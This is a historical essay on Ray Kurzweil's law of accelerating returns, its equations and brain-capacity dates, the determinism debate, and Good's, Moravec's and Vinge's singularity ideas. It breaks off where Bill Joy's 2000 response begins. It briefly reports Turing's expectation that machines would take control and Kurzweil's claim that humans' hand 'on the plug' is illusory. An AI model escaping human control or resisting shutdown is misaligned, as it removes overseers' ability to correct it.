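# Ray Kurzweil, accelerating technology and the belief that it cannot be stopped: the background to the AI debate of the 2000s

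## The ideas and the people before 1999

Around the year 2000, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and several other technologists argued that technological progress speeds up exponentially, that machines would pass human intelligence within a few decades, and that nobody could stop the process. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed that progress was accelerating but denied that people were powerless to stop it, and proposed leaving some technologies undeveloped. The dispute that followed covered genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, a category that included artificial intelligence (AI). It supplied many of the arguments people still use about whether to build advanced AI.

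Hardly any of those arguments were new in 2000. Writers had been charting the acceleration of technology for a century, and for about fifty years they had been asking whether anyone controlled it.

### Three claims that travel together

People on all sides of the debate tended to conflate three claims. The first is the empirical claim that technology progresses at an accelerating rate. The second, the inevitability thesis, is a claim about politics and economics. It holds that if people can build a useful technology, someone will, whatever anyone decides. The third is the value judgment that progress ought to continue.

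Accelerating progress in a technology can still be stopped. Airliners cruised at roughly 100 miles an hour in the late 1920s and at nearly 600 by 1960, and anyone extending that curve would have expected routine supersonic travel by the 1980s. But Congress cut off money for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. Fuel costs probably did as much as the law to prevent routine supersonic travel. Passengers in 1999 flew no faster than their parents had. Speeds had risen while manufacturers, airlines and governments were willing to pay for faster aircraft, and stopped rising when they no longer were. A technology can also be hard to stop without advancing quickly. Distilling is an old and slow-moving craft, and American Prohibition still failed to suppress it.

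Showing that something is inevitable also does not show that it is good. Medieval Europe could not stop the plague, for example, but the plague was still a disaster. Conversely, someone may think progress is good but fragile, and campaign for research budgets for that reason. The two claims do have one real connection. If nobody can stop a technology, the only question left is how to prepare for it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the inevitability thesis is true, and a rising curve is not enough to show whether it is.

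### Exponential growth, S-curves and Moore's law

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. The American historian Henry Adams gave an example in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904; Standard Ebooks edition). In 1905 a traveller could, for a small sum, hire 30,000 steam horsepower to cross the ocean. Adams halved the figure for every ten years he went back and reached 234 horsepower for 1835. On these figures, power doubled seven times between 1835 and 1905, a 128-fold increase. If ships had instead gained a fixed 234 horsepower every decade, they would have had 1,872 by 1905. Adams calculated the 1835 figure from the assumed doubling rather than measuring it, though he judged it accurate enough. His example therefore illustrates exponential growth but does not prove it.

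Growth in a finite world usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off at some limit. For example, in a town of 1,000 households, ten of which own a telephone, the number of owners might almost double each year at first, but growth would slow as buyers ran out. If N households owned a telephone one year, N × (1 − N/1,000) more would buy one the next.

| Year | Doubling every year | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
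|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 160 | 149 |
| 6 | 640 | 474 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 924 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,000 |

Up to the fourth year the columns differ by less than a tenth, so with ordinary errors in the data an observer could not tell which curve the town was on. This is the basic difficulty with any argument from a rising trend.

Moore's law was the trend that mattered most in 2000. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million, which works out to a doubling about every 2.2 years. Moore's law is an observation about an industry, and partly a target, since chip companies planned their products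 around it. It covers only the number of components on a chip, so extending it to intelligence, or to technology in general, takes a further argument.

### Acceleration from Adams to Vinge

Adams reckoned that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he took coal as a gauge of the power that society commanded. He then extended the acceleration back to 1400 by guessing the doubling times, remarking that the exact period mattered little once the reader accepted the acceleration. He also went from describing the curve to fatalism about it, writing that a law of acceleration would not relax for human convenience and that resistance to it was "futile and fatal". Yet he allowed in the same chapter that if the human mind grew like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

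He forecast that Americans living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal output about a thousandfold over the twentieth century, but it rose about sixfold, and total energy use rose about tenfold. A defender can reply that acceleration had by then moved from energy to information, but the case for acceleration then depends heavily on what one chooses to count.

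The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann, a designer of early computers. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam did not say which of them used the phrase, though later writers have credited von Neumann. The phrase fits the views of von Neumann (1955), who had told the readers of *Fortune* in *Can we survive technology?* that technological evolution was still accelerating. He worried that the industrial revolution, which had eased its tensions by spreading over ever larger areas, was running out of room on Earth.

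Other writers thought machines would cause the acceleration. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this passage near the start of the subject. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, which Good guessed would happen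 in 1978.

The idea took its best-known form three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

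Whereas Adams had extrapolated a historical trend, Good made a conditional claim. It depends mainly on whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to keep going. In 1962 he had conceded that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely. The mechanism also doesn't imply a date. Good now thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but this was wrong, as his earlier date of 1978 had been.

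Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict when computer hardware would match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does well enough to compare it with computer vision programs. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extended past trends and predicted that cheap machines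 would have that capacity in the 2020s.

Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is imprecise. In the 1980s he had scaled up the same retina figure by neuron count instead of size and got an estimate a tenth as large, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His check against chess is even weaker. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but no independent evidence establishes that fraction.

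But if computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years. The more serious doubt is whether hardware determines the pace of AI progress at all. Moravec thought it did, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought these ideas together in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow, caused by the use of technology to create greater-than-human intelligence. Without such intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches". Theாterm later came to be used more loosely for any period of change that fast. He thought greater-than-human intelligence might come from intelligent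 computers, large networks "waking up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. Once such minds were driving progress, he argued, they would create still better minds on a shorter time scale, and older models for predicting human affairs would stop working.

Vinge gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Estimates varied widely even among those who expected success. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge cited, most participants thought hardware as powerful as a brain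 was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than others assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, that gap would take about 66 years to close.

### Is anyone in charge of technology?

Vinge believed that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent. Von Neumann had already made much of the general case against prohibition in the second half of his 1955 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with a commentary. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Military secrecy attempts something similar and lasts perhaps five years. A ban would also have to be worldwide, because harmful techniques have military uses and whoever broke the ban would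 gain an advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it would exist only in a world that had already solved its international problems. He added that prohibition went against the ethos of the industrial age, and that people might accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

"For progress there is no cure," he concluded, and recommended patience and day-to-day judgment. He thought the danger was intrinsic to technology, and when he discussed deliberate changes to the climate, he warned that people's ability to make such changes was no guide to whether they should. He expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, but Fabius Maximus observes that more than sixty years later the science was still not close to the detailed prediction that such intervention would require.

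Historians and philosophers discuss the same question as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. This definition combines the idea that new techniques drive social change with the idea that technical change has no social cause, or none that anyone can redirect. The inevitability thesis needs the second idea, because a person who holds only the first can still believe that people choose which machines to build. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Chandler (1995) makes the standard complaint against determinism, that it explains change mechanically, by a single cause, when causes and effects in society are hard even to tell apart.

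The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the darkest version of this idea in 1954, in a book translated into English as *The Technological Society*. He used the word "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Once a more efficient method exists, people who decline it lose to those who adopt it, so they have little real choice. The new method then causes problems that call for more technique. Ellul hated the result, but he denied being a fatalist. He thought a general war, an act of God or a widespread awakening to the danger could change the outcome.

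The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a milder view. He pointed out that separate inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, and that technology seldom leaps ahead, because each stage needs the knowledge and manufacturing skill of the one before. Industrial machinery, for example, could not be built until there were metalworkers and machine tools able to make its parts. This supports a fixed order of invention but not a fixed speed. Heilbroner also limited his thesis, since societies decide how much research to pay for and how readily to accept the results. He suggested that determinism applies mainly to a period in which markets have freed technical change but the means of guiding it are still rudimentary. If so, the inability to steer technology comes from weak institutions, which people can improve.

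In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many writers had come to feel that technology was out of control. He took the feeling seriously but gave it a political explanation, without accepting that machines have a will or a destiny. Large technical systems are expensive and rigid, and the organisations that run them try to secure what they need to survive. They influence their regulators, cultivate demand for what they provide, and look for new missions to suit the equipment they already own. Winner called this reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means.

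People who celebrate autonomous technology may describe much the same drift, but tell the public to adapt to it. Winner, who later testified before Congress on nanotechnology, considered this drift a failure of citizenship. He proposed that people experimentally disconnect themselves from some of their systems to find out which ones they really depend on. On his account, the inevitability thesis can accurately describe how a society behaves even when that society is able to act differently. Believing the thesis can also help make it true, since a government that thinks a ban is hopeless will not negotiate one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

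### Kurzweil and the state of AI in 1999

Kurzweil came to these questions as an engineer who had already developed commercial products. In high school he built a computer that composed music and demonstrated it on national television. He later founded companies that sold reading machines for the blind, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. The reading machines and the speech-recognition software depended on pattern recognition, which he regarded as central to intelligence.

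In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 2000, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He also expected a telephone that translates speech by 2010. He predicted that sometime between 2020 and 2070 a machine would convincingly pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. He admitted that exponential trends do not last forever, but thought that computing power could still grow by a factor of millions. Jay Garfield, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, found him clear about fields he had worked in and "sloppy and vague" about philosophy. In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he presented the acceleration as a law and named it the law of accelerating returns.

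The AI of that year gave modest support to such ambitions. Programs could beat any human at chess, take dictation from a speaker who had trained them, and read printed text. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van had steered itself for 98 percent of a drive across the United States, while its human crew worked the throttle and brakes. Moravec linked such successes to computing power, noting that the machines available to roboticists had stayed at about 1 MIPS until 1990 and reached 100 by the middle of the decade. The largest experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars each and ran at a few million MIPS, a few percent of his estimate of the brain's computing power.

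AI had achieved little outside such narrow tasks. Translation software produced rough and often comic results. No program could reliably identify what was in an ordinary photograph or hold an open-ended conversation, and the best programs for the board game Go lost to competent amateurs.

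## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999–2001

Kurzweil introduced his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and added equations two years later in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). The law holds that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He counted technology as one such process and as a continuation of biological evolution. On his timeline, the first cells took billions of years to develop. After DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion took only tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years and the first tools tens of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread in less than ten years.

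The main mechanism is that each generation of technology speeds up the design of the next. In a talk that the online magazine Edge published, Kurzweil recalled that engineers had designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers. Half a century later, a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out a dozen levels of detail below them. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, and Kurzweil argued that this makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.

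Kurzweil called any single approach to a task a paradigm, and held that each paradigm runs into limits and follows an S-curve. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, wrote that near the top of the curve, pressure builds for a replacement, research money flows towards it, and the replacement is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until any smaller tube would not hold a vacuum. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The new paradigm begins its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

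The long-term exponential trend continues only if each new paradigm arrives on time and improves the technology by about as large a multiple as the last one did. Suppose that each approach improves a technology a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. Four in a row give a trillionfold improvement in eighty years, and the curve looks almost smooth on a chart of the whole period. If the fifth yields only a tenfold gain, the long-term trend slows too. Feedback explains why engineers look for a successor and why they have better tools for the search, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

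François Meyer and Jacques Vallée had drawn a different lesson from similar charts in 1975. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes their work in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). They found faster-than-exponential growth, made up of smaller S-curves, in power, speed, typesetting and other fields. They did not think this growth could continue without limit, and expected either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe to end it.

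### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each he estimated price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy in constant dollars. This measure is broader than the component count of Moore's law because it also reflects improvements in circuit design, memory and organisation.

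The machines belonged to five paradigms. The first were the electromechanical tabulators used in the 1890 United States census, followed by relay machines such as those British codebreakers used in the Second World War. Next came vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, then the transistor machines used in the first space launches, and finally personal computers built from integrated circuits. Moore's law was therefore only the latest stage of a trend that had begun decades before the first chip.

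Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. He reported that price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and that by 2001 it was doubling every year.

These numbers are rough data. Kurzweil chose the machines, and comparing a census tabulator with a desktop computer requires judgment about what counts as a calculation. His series was also not independent of Moravec's. The source list for a later version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes one of Moravec's books and his table of processors.

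The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled another series in *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), published the same year as Kurzweil's essay. It shows perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, a sharp acceleration around the war, and growth averaging about 55 percent a year from then until 2001. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his own set of machines rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. Both series show that computing improved enormously, and faster after 1940 than before. But in Nordhaus's figures much of the acceleration looks like a single break when electronic computing arrived, which is weak evidence for a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

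Kurzweil also cited exponential trends in memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet. He liked the example of the human genome project, which critics had dismissed because at the initial speed it would have taken thousands of years. But the speed of sequencing doubled every year, and researchers finished on schedule. A project that doubles its speed every year for fifteen years has done only 3 percent of the work after ten years and does half of it in the last year. Kurzweil thought most forecasters made the same mistake as the critics by assuming that the current pace of change would continue, which he called the "intuitive linear" view.

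The cause of the trend was more contentious. Randy Isaac, who ran basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was just a set of expectations and goals that the industry shared. Kurzweil saw it as one manifestation of a deeper evolutionary process. If Isaac was right, the curve depends on companies continuing to coordinate and invest, and could end if their plans changed. The chart doesn't settle the disagreement, since the line would be smooth under either explanation for as long as companies kept investing. But the curve began long before the chip industry had any shared goals, which somewhat supports Kurzweil's view.

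### The equations

To explain why growth should accelerate, Kurzweil wrote down a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so if W0 is the knowledge at the start,

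W = W0 × e^(C1 × C2 × t)

The feedback between tools and progress therefore produces an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time. It does not produce the upward bend in the chart. For that Kurzweil added N, the amount that the world spends on computation, and assumed that N grows exponentially at some rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending as well as to computing power, so dW/dt = C2 × N × V. Collecting the constants into k,

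dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W

The percentage growth rate of W at any moment is k × e^(gt), which is itself growing exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential:

W = W0 × exp[(k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which Kurzweil mistakenly called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential in t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage and eventually becomes far larger. Kurzweil printed the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but Sandberg repeated the t-squared form in 2009 and also called it a double exponential. The error did not affect Kurzweil's dates,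 because he took them from a separate curve fitted directly to the 49 machines.

That fitted curve is a real double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The fitted curve has the same form as the correct solution, so one can check whether the model explains it. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending on computation. The growth rate on the fitted curve rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year, so spending must have risen at the same pace for the model to produce the curve. The Singularity Is Near puts the resources going into computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply roughly $280 billion in 1900. That is far too much for an industry that then made adding machines and punched-card tabulators, so actual spending must have grown much faster than 1.2 percent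 a year. Either extra money had steeply diminishing effects, which the equations leave out, or something else caused the acceleration. The model shows that growing resources could make the growth rate rise, but it does not reproduce the rise that Kurzweil measured.

### Moravec's route to infinity

Small changes to these assumptions lead to a very different forecast. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the same two quantities but reasoned that innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better algorithm halves the work, a better processor design doubles the speed and a better circuit doubles the number of components, the three together give an eightfold gain. Computing power should then rise exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W).

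If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge (W) rises in a straight line and computing power (V) follows an ordinary Moore's law. Moravec then supposed that only computers add to knowledge, so that dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero. Computing power is 1/8 at t = −8, 1/4 at t = −4, 1/2 at t = −2 and 1 at t = −1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and V becomes infinite at t = 0. V still becomes infinite in a finite time if people also contribute at a steady pace. Moravec remarked that the computers-only curve might be mistaken for an exponential around t = −1.

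Kurzweil's double exponential also has a shrinking doubling time, but how far it shrinks depends on elapsed time. On his fitted curve, the doubling time halves about every 57 years, however many doublings occur in that period, so the numbers become enormous but never infinite.

Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes longer to search. He tried weaker versions. Knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when computing power, V, rose only with e to the square root, or even the fourth root, of knowledge, W. The same happened when V was W squared, as it would be if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. It did not happen when V equalled W. In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he showed that a quantity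 that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to the power (n + 1)/n becomes infinite at time n. With an exponent of 2 that happens at time 1, with 1.1 at time 10 and with 1.01 at time 100. With an exponent of 1 or less, the quantity never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil knew that innovations multiply, and he gave much the same examples as Moravec. He called his own assumption, that V is proportional to W, conservative. This assumption keeps his results finite, and so does his treatment of spending. He said that greater effectiveness draws in more resources, which makes spending depend on progress, but in his equations spending (N) depends only on the date. Sandberg points out that if N responded to W at all, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, and that it is not clear why Kurzweil left this feedback out.

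*The Singularity Is Near* gives two reasons for stopping at a double exponential. The first, that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, is sensible but comes from outside the model. The second, that the trends so far match a double exponential, is weak because several of these curves look alike until shortly before they separate. Sandberg thinks an infinity in a growth model marks the point where factors the model omits must take over, as infinities do in the theory of gravity. For example, Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes a message from the programmer Hal Finney, who objected that diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people would prevent knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. His objection applies to Kurzweil's equations as much as to Moravec's.

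### A date for the human brain

Kurzweil's best-known dates come from extending the fitted curve. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

On this curve, $1,000 of machinery in 1900 took about 28 hours to do a single calculation. The rows up to 2000 summarise data, and the last two are extrapolations that assume computing will keep improving at an ever faster rate.

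To compare computers with brains, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The numbers of neurons and connections are rough biological estimates. Treating each signal across a connection as one calculation is an assumption about which features of the brain matter for thought.

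Setting the curve equal to 2 × 10^16 gives the date. The logarithm of that number is 16.3, so 6 × 3.4^x − 11 must equal 16.3, where x is the time since 1900 in centuries. Then 3.4^x is 4.55 and x is 1.238, which puts the date late in 2023. The same method gives 2037 for one brain's capacity to cost one cent, and 2049 for $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains. Elsewhere in the essay Kurzweil used rounder dates, which don't quite fit the curve. He expected personal computers to match a brain by around 2020, and $1,000 to buy the capacity of about a thousand brains by 2030, though the formula gives about 140 for that year.

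Kurzweil argued that errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly matter, and on his curve this is true. Moravec's estimate was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. If an instruction counts as a calculation, that brings the date forward by only seven years, to 2016. The 2005 appendix lowers Kurzweil's estimate to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces only what each region of the brain does, and raises it to 10^19 for one that includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. The lower figure still gives 2023 after rounding, and the higher one gives 2031.

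The choice of growth rate makes much more difference. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 14 months, the date would move from 2023 to 2027. With a doubling every two years, it would be about 2046. From 2000 onwards Kurzweil also used a different unit of measurement, counting calculations of the kind that neural networks use, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. By his own estimate, this change brings the date forward by about six years.

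### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted claim is that people would experience about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil derived this figure from a separate assumption that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade.

The total depends on how one adds up the decades. If the rate is 1 in 2000 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. This is too high, because the rate is lower until the end of each decade. With continuous doubling, the sum is 10/ln 2 × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil apparently used the closing rates. He also said that a century of progress would take 25 years, which is exactly what that method gives, whereas continuous doubling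 gives 30.

The difference between 14,800 and 20,460 hardly matters if the premise is right, but Kurzweil had little evidence for the premise. No one had measured a "year of progress". He relied on the time that major innovations took to spread, which he put at a century or two around the year 1000 and at only a few years by 2000. Those figures imply much slower acceleration than a doubling every decade. A fall from 150 years to three is between five and six halvings in a thousand years. Had the time halved every decade since 1900, an innovation that took three years to spread in 2000 would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900. So if progress was doubling every decade, it had been doing so only for a short time, and Kurzweil was projecting a recent trend across a whole century.

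Kurzweil's figures for computing don't support the assumption either. By his account, price-performance was improving about a thousandfold per decade, while the overall rate of progress only doubled. This suggests that very large gains in computing power bring modest gains in everything else. His model, however, assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in direct proportion to the computing power available. He could answer that computers help computer design more than they help other fields, but then a curve for computing would be weak evidence about technology as a whole.

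### Why he thought the limits were distant

Kurzweil replied to the standard objection that resources run out, as food does for rabbits newly arrived in Australia. He argued that an evolutionary process draws on two practically unlimited resources. One is the order the process has already created, meaning its stock of tools and designs, which grows as it is used. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets.

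Neither of these is energy, money or physical space, so the reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. Kurzweil dealt with the physical limits separately, accepting that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the features on a chip would be only a few atoms wide. He expected the sixth paradigm to be circuits built in three dimensions, as the brain is. He favoured carbon nanotubes as the material and listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the alternatives. He also thought matter and energy would eventually limit computation itself. On his models, this would not happen before 2100 but would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

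Kurzweil's forecast can be roughly checked against his own numbers. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a brain, or 2 × 10^22 calculations per second. The capacity he expected $1,000 to buy in 2049 would then fill about 10,000 cubic inches, roughly the volume of a small refrigerator. That size is practical if someone can manufacture the circuitry for $1,000 and keep it cool. Ten years later, the forecast requires the same amount of circuitry to cost one cent. By then, nanotubes as he described them would probably not be enough, and the curve would need a seventh paradigm, which he did not name.

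Kurzweil was confident that new paradigms would keep arriving because computing had already changed paradigm four times. That is decent evidence that engineers can find successors, and in 2001 several candidate technologies already worked in laboratories. But four successes in one industry are a small sample for inferring a law of all technology, especially since aircraft makers had the same incentives to keep increasing speed and found no affordable successor to the subsonic jet.

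### From hardware to minds

Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. He said the harder part was the "software of intelligence", meaning how a mind is organised and what it knows. Even so, he predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2029, only a few years after he expected cheap hardware to match the brain.

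He thought the most promising route was to copy the brain's design. Researchers could already freeze a brain, slice it thinly and examine each layer, but too slowly and coarsely to record every connection in a human brain. Scanners that worked from outside the skull were also improving. Kurzweil expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up. Engineers would work out what each region computes and rebuild it in faster circuits, without having to copy every neuron.

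To show that the task was manageable, Kurzweil estimated how much information the brain's design contains. A complete description of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome holds only about a billion, much of it repetitive. He reckoned that the part describing the brain's initial design would compress to about 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word. The rest comes from growth and experience. This argument limits how long the instructions can be, but it does not show that they are easy to understand, because they work through the chemistry of a developing embryo, and even short instructions can produce something very hard to analyse.

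Kurzweil had some early experimental support. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modelled part of the human hearing system from studies of its neurons, and his software could locate and identify sounds in real time. In San Diego, scientists connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of pattern as a fully biological one. These results show that people can reproduce small circuits whose function they already understand. Kurzweil extrapolated from them to language, planning and judgment, without the kind of long data series he had for computing. He assumed that the law would lead to better brain scans, and that understanding would soon follow.

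Kurzweil saw another route to human-level machine intelligence besides copying the brain. He expected computers to understand written documents by the second decade of the century, and then to read the world's literature and gather knowledge for themselves. He thought a machine that reached human level by any route would quickly surpass it, because computers are faster than neurons, remember perfectly and can share what they have learned by copying a file, which people cannot do.

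This would bring about the Singularity, which Kurzweil defined as change so rapid that it ruptures human history. His equations, unlike Moravec's, kept growth finite, and only people who had not enhanced their minds would see the change as a rupture. He expected humans to merge with their machines and thought that the resulting civilisation would still be human. He also wrote that progress would get out of people's control, and that the illusion of having "our hand 'on the plug'" would not last.

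His equations do not support that last claim. Knowledge grows at the rate C2 × N × V, where N is the money that people decide to spend. If spending stays level, growth slows to an ordinary exponential, and if spending stops, so does growth. Kurzweil assumed that N would keep rising because it always had. He thought it remarkable that so many separate contests between inventors and firms had produced such smooth curves, which does suggest that no single company or laboratory makes much difference. Whether governments acting together could make a difference is a political question, which he addressed separately when he argued against relinquishment.

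## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies, 2000

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil both spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference organised by the writer George Gilder. Joy was in the hotel bar afterwards with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve ever faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that this was impossible, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear an inventor he admired describe them as a near-term prospect. Searle's objection offered little comfort, because a machine could displace people without being conscious.

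Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before publication. Joy felt sure it understated the dangers, and he published his answer, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in the April issue of *Wired*. The issue was out by mid-March, when a Canadian newspaper printed a response, later republished in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (Sawyer, 2015). Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design the Java programming language and three families of microprocessor, so opponents could hardly dismiss him as ignorant of computers or hostile to them.

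### Thirty more years of Moore's law

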